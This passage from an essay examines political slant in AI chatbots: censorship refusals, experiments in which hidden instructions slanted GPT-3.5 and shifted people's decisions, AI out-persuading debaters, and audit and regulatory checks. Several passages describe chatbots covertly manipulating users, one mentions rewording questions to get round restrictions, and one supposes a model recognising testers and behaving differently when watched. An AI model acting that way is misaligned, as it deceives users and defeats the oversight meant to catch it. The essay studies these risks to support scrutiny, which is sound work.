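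However, the models were less selective than the human censors. They refused some criticism that had nothing to do with organising, even though they could tell criticism from organising when tested. Liu and colleagues suggest the reason is commercial, since a company may get into trouble for allowing too much but seldom for blocking too much.

The comparison cannot show that Chinese law caused the refusals, because models from different countries also differ in their data and design. The restrictions were also not very secure, since the strictest models were not the hardest to get round. But the restrictions may still work on most people, who won't try rewording their question.

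Users can see when a chatbot refuses to answer. It is harder to notice when it changes the subject instead, as the models more often did in Chinese. Researchers can count deleted posts on a social network because the posts were public before they disappeared, but only the user sees a chatbot decline to help.

### What one conversation can do

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), a team based mainly at the University of Washington, tested whether a slanted chatbot changes people's decisions. They randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without telling them that it might be biased. They slanted the chatbot with hidden instructions, much as a company could.

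In one task, people used a chatbot to learn about obscure political questions, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Most asked what the thing was, as they might with a search engine. On subjects that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative version of the chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of moving further in a conservative direction as Democrats who used the neutral one. On subjects that liberals usually support, the conservative version reduced support in both parties. The liberal version had no more effect there than the neutral version, because the neutral version, despite being meant to be neutral, had already moved people of both parties in a liberal direction.

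In the other task, people acted as a mayor dividing money among four services and then discussed their plan with the chatbot. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and welfare by 2.7, and gave the money to veterans and public safety. Republicans who used the liberal version moved about as much money the other way. The bias influenced people who noticed it as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less.

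The topics were unfamiliar, the budget was imaginary, and the chatbot was explicitly told to take a side. The study shows that a hidden slant can change a choice made minutes later, but it gives little evidence about firmly held opinions or how long the change lasts.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test with stronger models. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with an AI system or a human, without being told which. In three of the experiments, the persuader argued for a position on a British policy issue. The researchers measured how much people's agreement changed on a scale from 0 to 100, and compared this with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political.

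| Persuader | Gain in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, prepared in advance and could earn prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

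The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words a message and replied almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a very good predictor of how persuasive it was. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people were poor at telling which were false.

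In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with AI raised the average gift by 21p, compared with 7p for conversations with professional fundraisers.

Most of this effect wore off within five to ten months. Among people who answered a second survey, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When people were later given a chance to donate, neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect.

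### From a conversation to public opinion

Suppose a third of a country's voters each discuss a referendum once with the same assistant, and it argues for one side as hard as the AI did in these experiments. If the conversations happen many months before the vote, average agreement across the whole electorate rises by about 0.6 points out of 100, which would matter only in a very close vote. If they happen the evening before, it rises by about 4 points, which could decide quite a few referendums.

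Both estimates are probably too high for a single conversation outside an experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to talk for a median of 14 minutes, and most voters would not talk for that long. Voters also hear from friends, newspapers and the other side. But people use a chatbot week after week, and no one knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. An owner who wanted lasting influence would presumably rely on small hints in thousands of ordinary answers, which neither experiment tested.

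Hackenburg and colleagues point to another way suppliers could gain power. If both sides in a campaign use the same company's AI, the company can decide which positions it will argue for. In their experiment, holding the AI to human length and speed reduced its effect by about 4 points, so a supplier could handicap a campaign without refusing to serve it, by making the AI's replies slower and shorter. The campaign might mistake this for a technical fault.

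### A newspaper page and a private answer

When a newspaper's owner slants its front page, everyone can see the same page. Rivals can attack it, readers can compare it with other papers, and historians can look it up. Usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer. The chatbot's owner could slant answers only for undecided voters in one region, for three weeks, and each voter would see a plausible reply with nothing to compare it to.

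It is less clear that tailoring makes an answer more convincing. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages matched to a person's psychology were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personal tailoring had only small effects. Tailoring may be more useful to an owner for hiding a slant than for making it more persuasive.

Outsiders can test a chatbot in a way they can't test a newspaper. A researcher can ask a chatbot about a scandal in one party, ask again with only the party's name changed, and repeat this with thousands of stories.

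A test needs many questions to detect a small slant in a chatbot. Suppose a fair chatbot would favour each of two parties half the time, and a slanted one would favour the first party 55 per cent of the time. With 41 pairs of questions, the slanted chatbot would favour that party about 23 times. A fair one would do so at least that often in about a quarter of such tests, so the result would not show that the chatbot was slanted. With 10,000 pairs, the slanted chatbot would favour the first party about 5,500 times, a number a fair one would almost never reach by chance.

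Even a tester who asked 10,000 questions from new accounts would miss a slant shown only to people in one town with a certain history of conversations. A tester may also examine the wrong product. Someone who judged Grok by its business version would have made that mistake. A company could also learn to recognise testers. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and reduced pollution only then. Researchers could avoid some of these problems by asking ordinary users to donate their conversations, though people who agree may not be typical.

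### Where a government can apply pressure

A government that wants to influence hundreds of newspapers has to deal with hundreds of editors, but if most people rely on a few AI companies, it needs to pressure only a few executives. The government may also be one of those companies' biggest customers.

The US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 shows how a government can put pressure on an AI company. The department wanted the right to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. That label also threatened its business with other defence contractors. Anthropic sued. In March a federal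 judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

The dispute was about what the government could do with the models, but a government could make the same threats over what models tell the public. In July 2025 Trump had already ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. A company that sells one model to everyone might find it easiest to adjust it for the public too.

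Size also helps a company resist. Anthropic could afford to lose a large customer and fight in two courts, which a local newspaper probably could not. However, the department still had a supplier after Anthropic refused. OpenAI announced its own agreement the same day, which it said had similar limits.

### What an inspector may see and compel

Whether an outside check works depends on what the inspector may look at and what happens if he finds something wrong.

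| Check | What outsiders may see | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that a company publishes | Whatever it chooses to post | Nothing |
| Tests by journalists and researchers | Answers to their own questions | Nothing |
| The European Commission, under the EU's AI Act | Documents, the model and, if necessary, its source code | Changes, withdrawal from the market and fines |
| Evaluators embedded in a company | Internal systems, as far as the company agrees | Nothing by law |
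| The White House accord | Whatever a company shows its auditor | Nothing by law |

The Commission has by far the strongest powers of the five. It can demand information from a company that makes a general-purpose model, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the act doesn't require political balance, so the Commission could take action against a slanted model only if the company had broken one of its duties, such as the duty to deal with serious risks to society. The Commission is also a public authority with its own political interests, and people who worry about governments pressuring AI companies may not want it to judge what is balanced.

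The act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, including the websites that supplied the most text. This is useful because much AI regulation applies later. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites a survey which found that AI rules concentrate on systems already in use, after the important design choices have been made. But a list of websites would reveal only part of what Waight and colleagues found, because nearly nine in ten of their matching documents came from sites that were not known government or news sites.

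Some American states have turned to auditors. Illinois has an audit law, but how well it guards against slant depends on what the auditor has to examine. An auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its own safety plan could approve a heavily slanted chatbot if the plan didn't cover slant. The early text of AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, required auditors to register with a state agency and gave the public a way to report misconduct. That would make it harder for a company to hire an unqualified auditor who favours it, but registered auditors would still need another law to give them access to the company.

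In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work within the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. These embedded evaluators could in principle see things that testers outside the company cannot, such as a proposed change to training before it reaches the public. But the company can limit what they see or end the arrangement, and they will find it hard to warn the public if they need permission to publish.

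The White House accord, which Trump and six technology companies signed later that month, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that breaks it may be embarrassed if the breach is discovered. The companies also made this promise to the same government that had tried to punish one of them seven months earlier.

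The instruction that protected Musk and Trump in February 2025 is a good test of these arrangements. An annual auditor would probably have missed it, because xAI removed it as soon as users complained. Users found it because they could read the instructions. A law could require every large AI company to keep a dated log of its standing instructions, published automatically whenever they change, with penalties for omissions. This would cost very little, and it would have shown whether the sentence that Willison could not find had ever been in use. The log would not reveal a slant that the company had trained into the model. To find one, an inspector would need the training records, earlier versions of the model for comparison, and a legal right to publish the findings.
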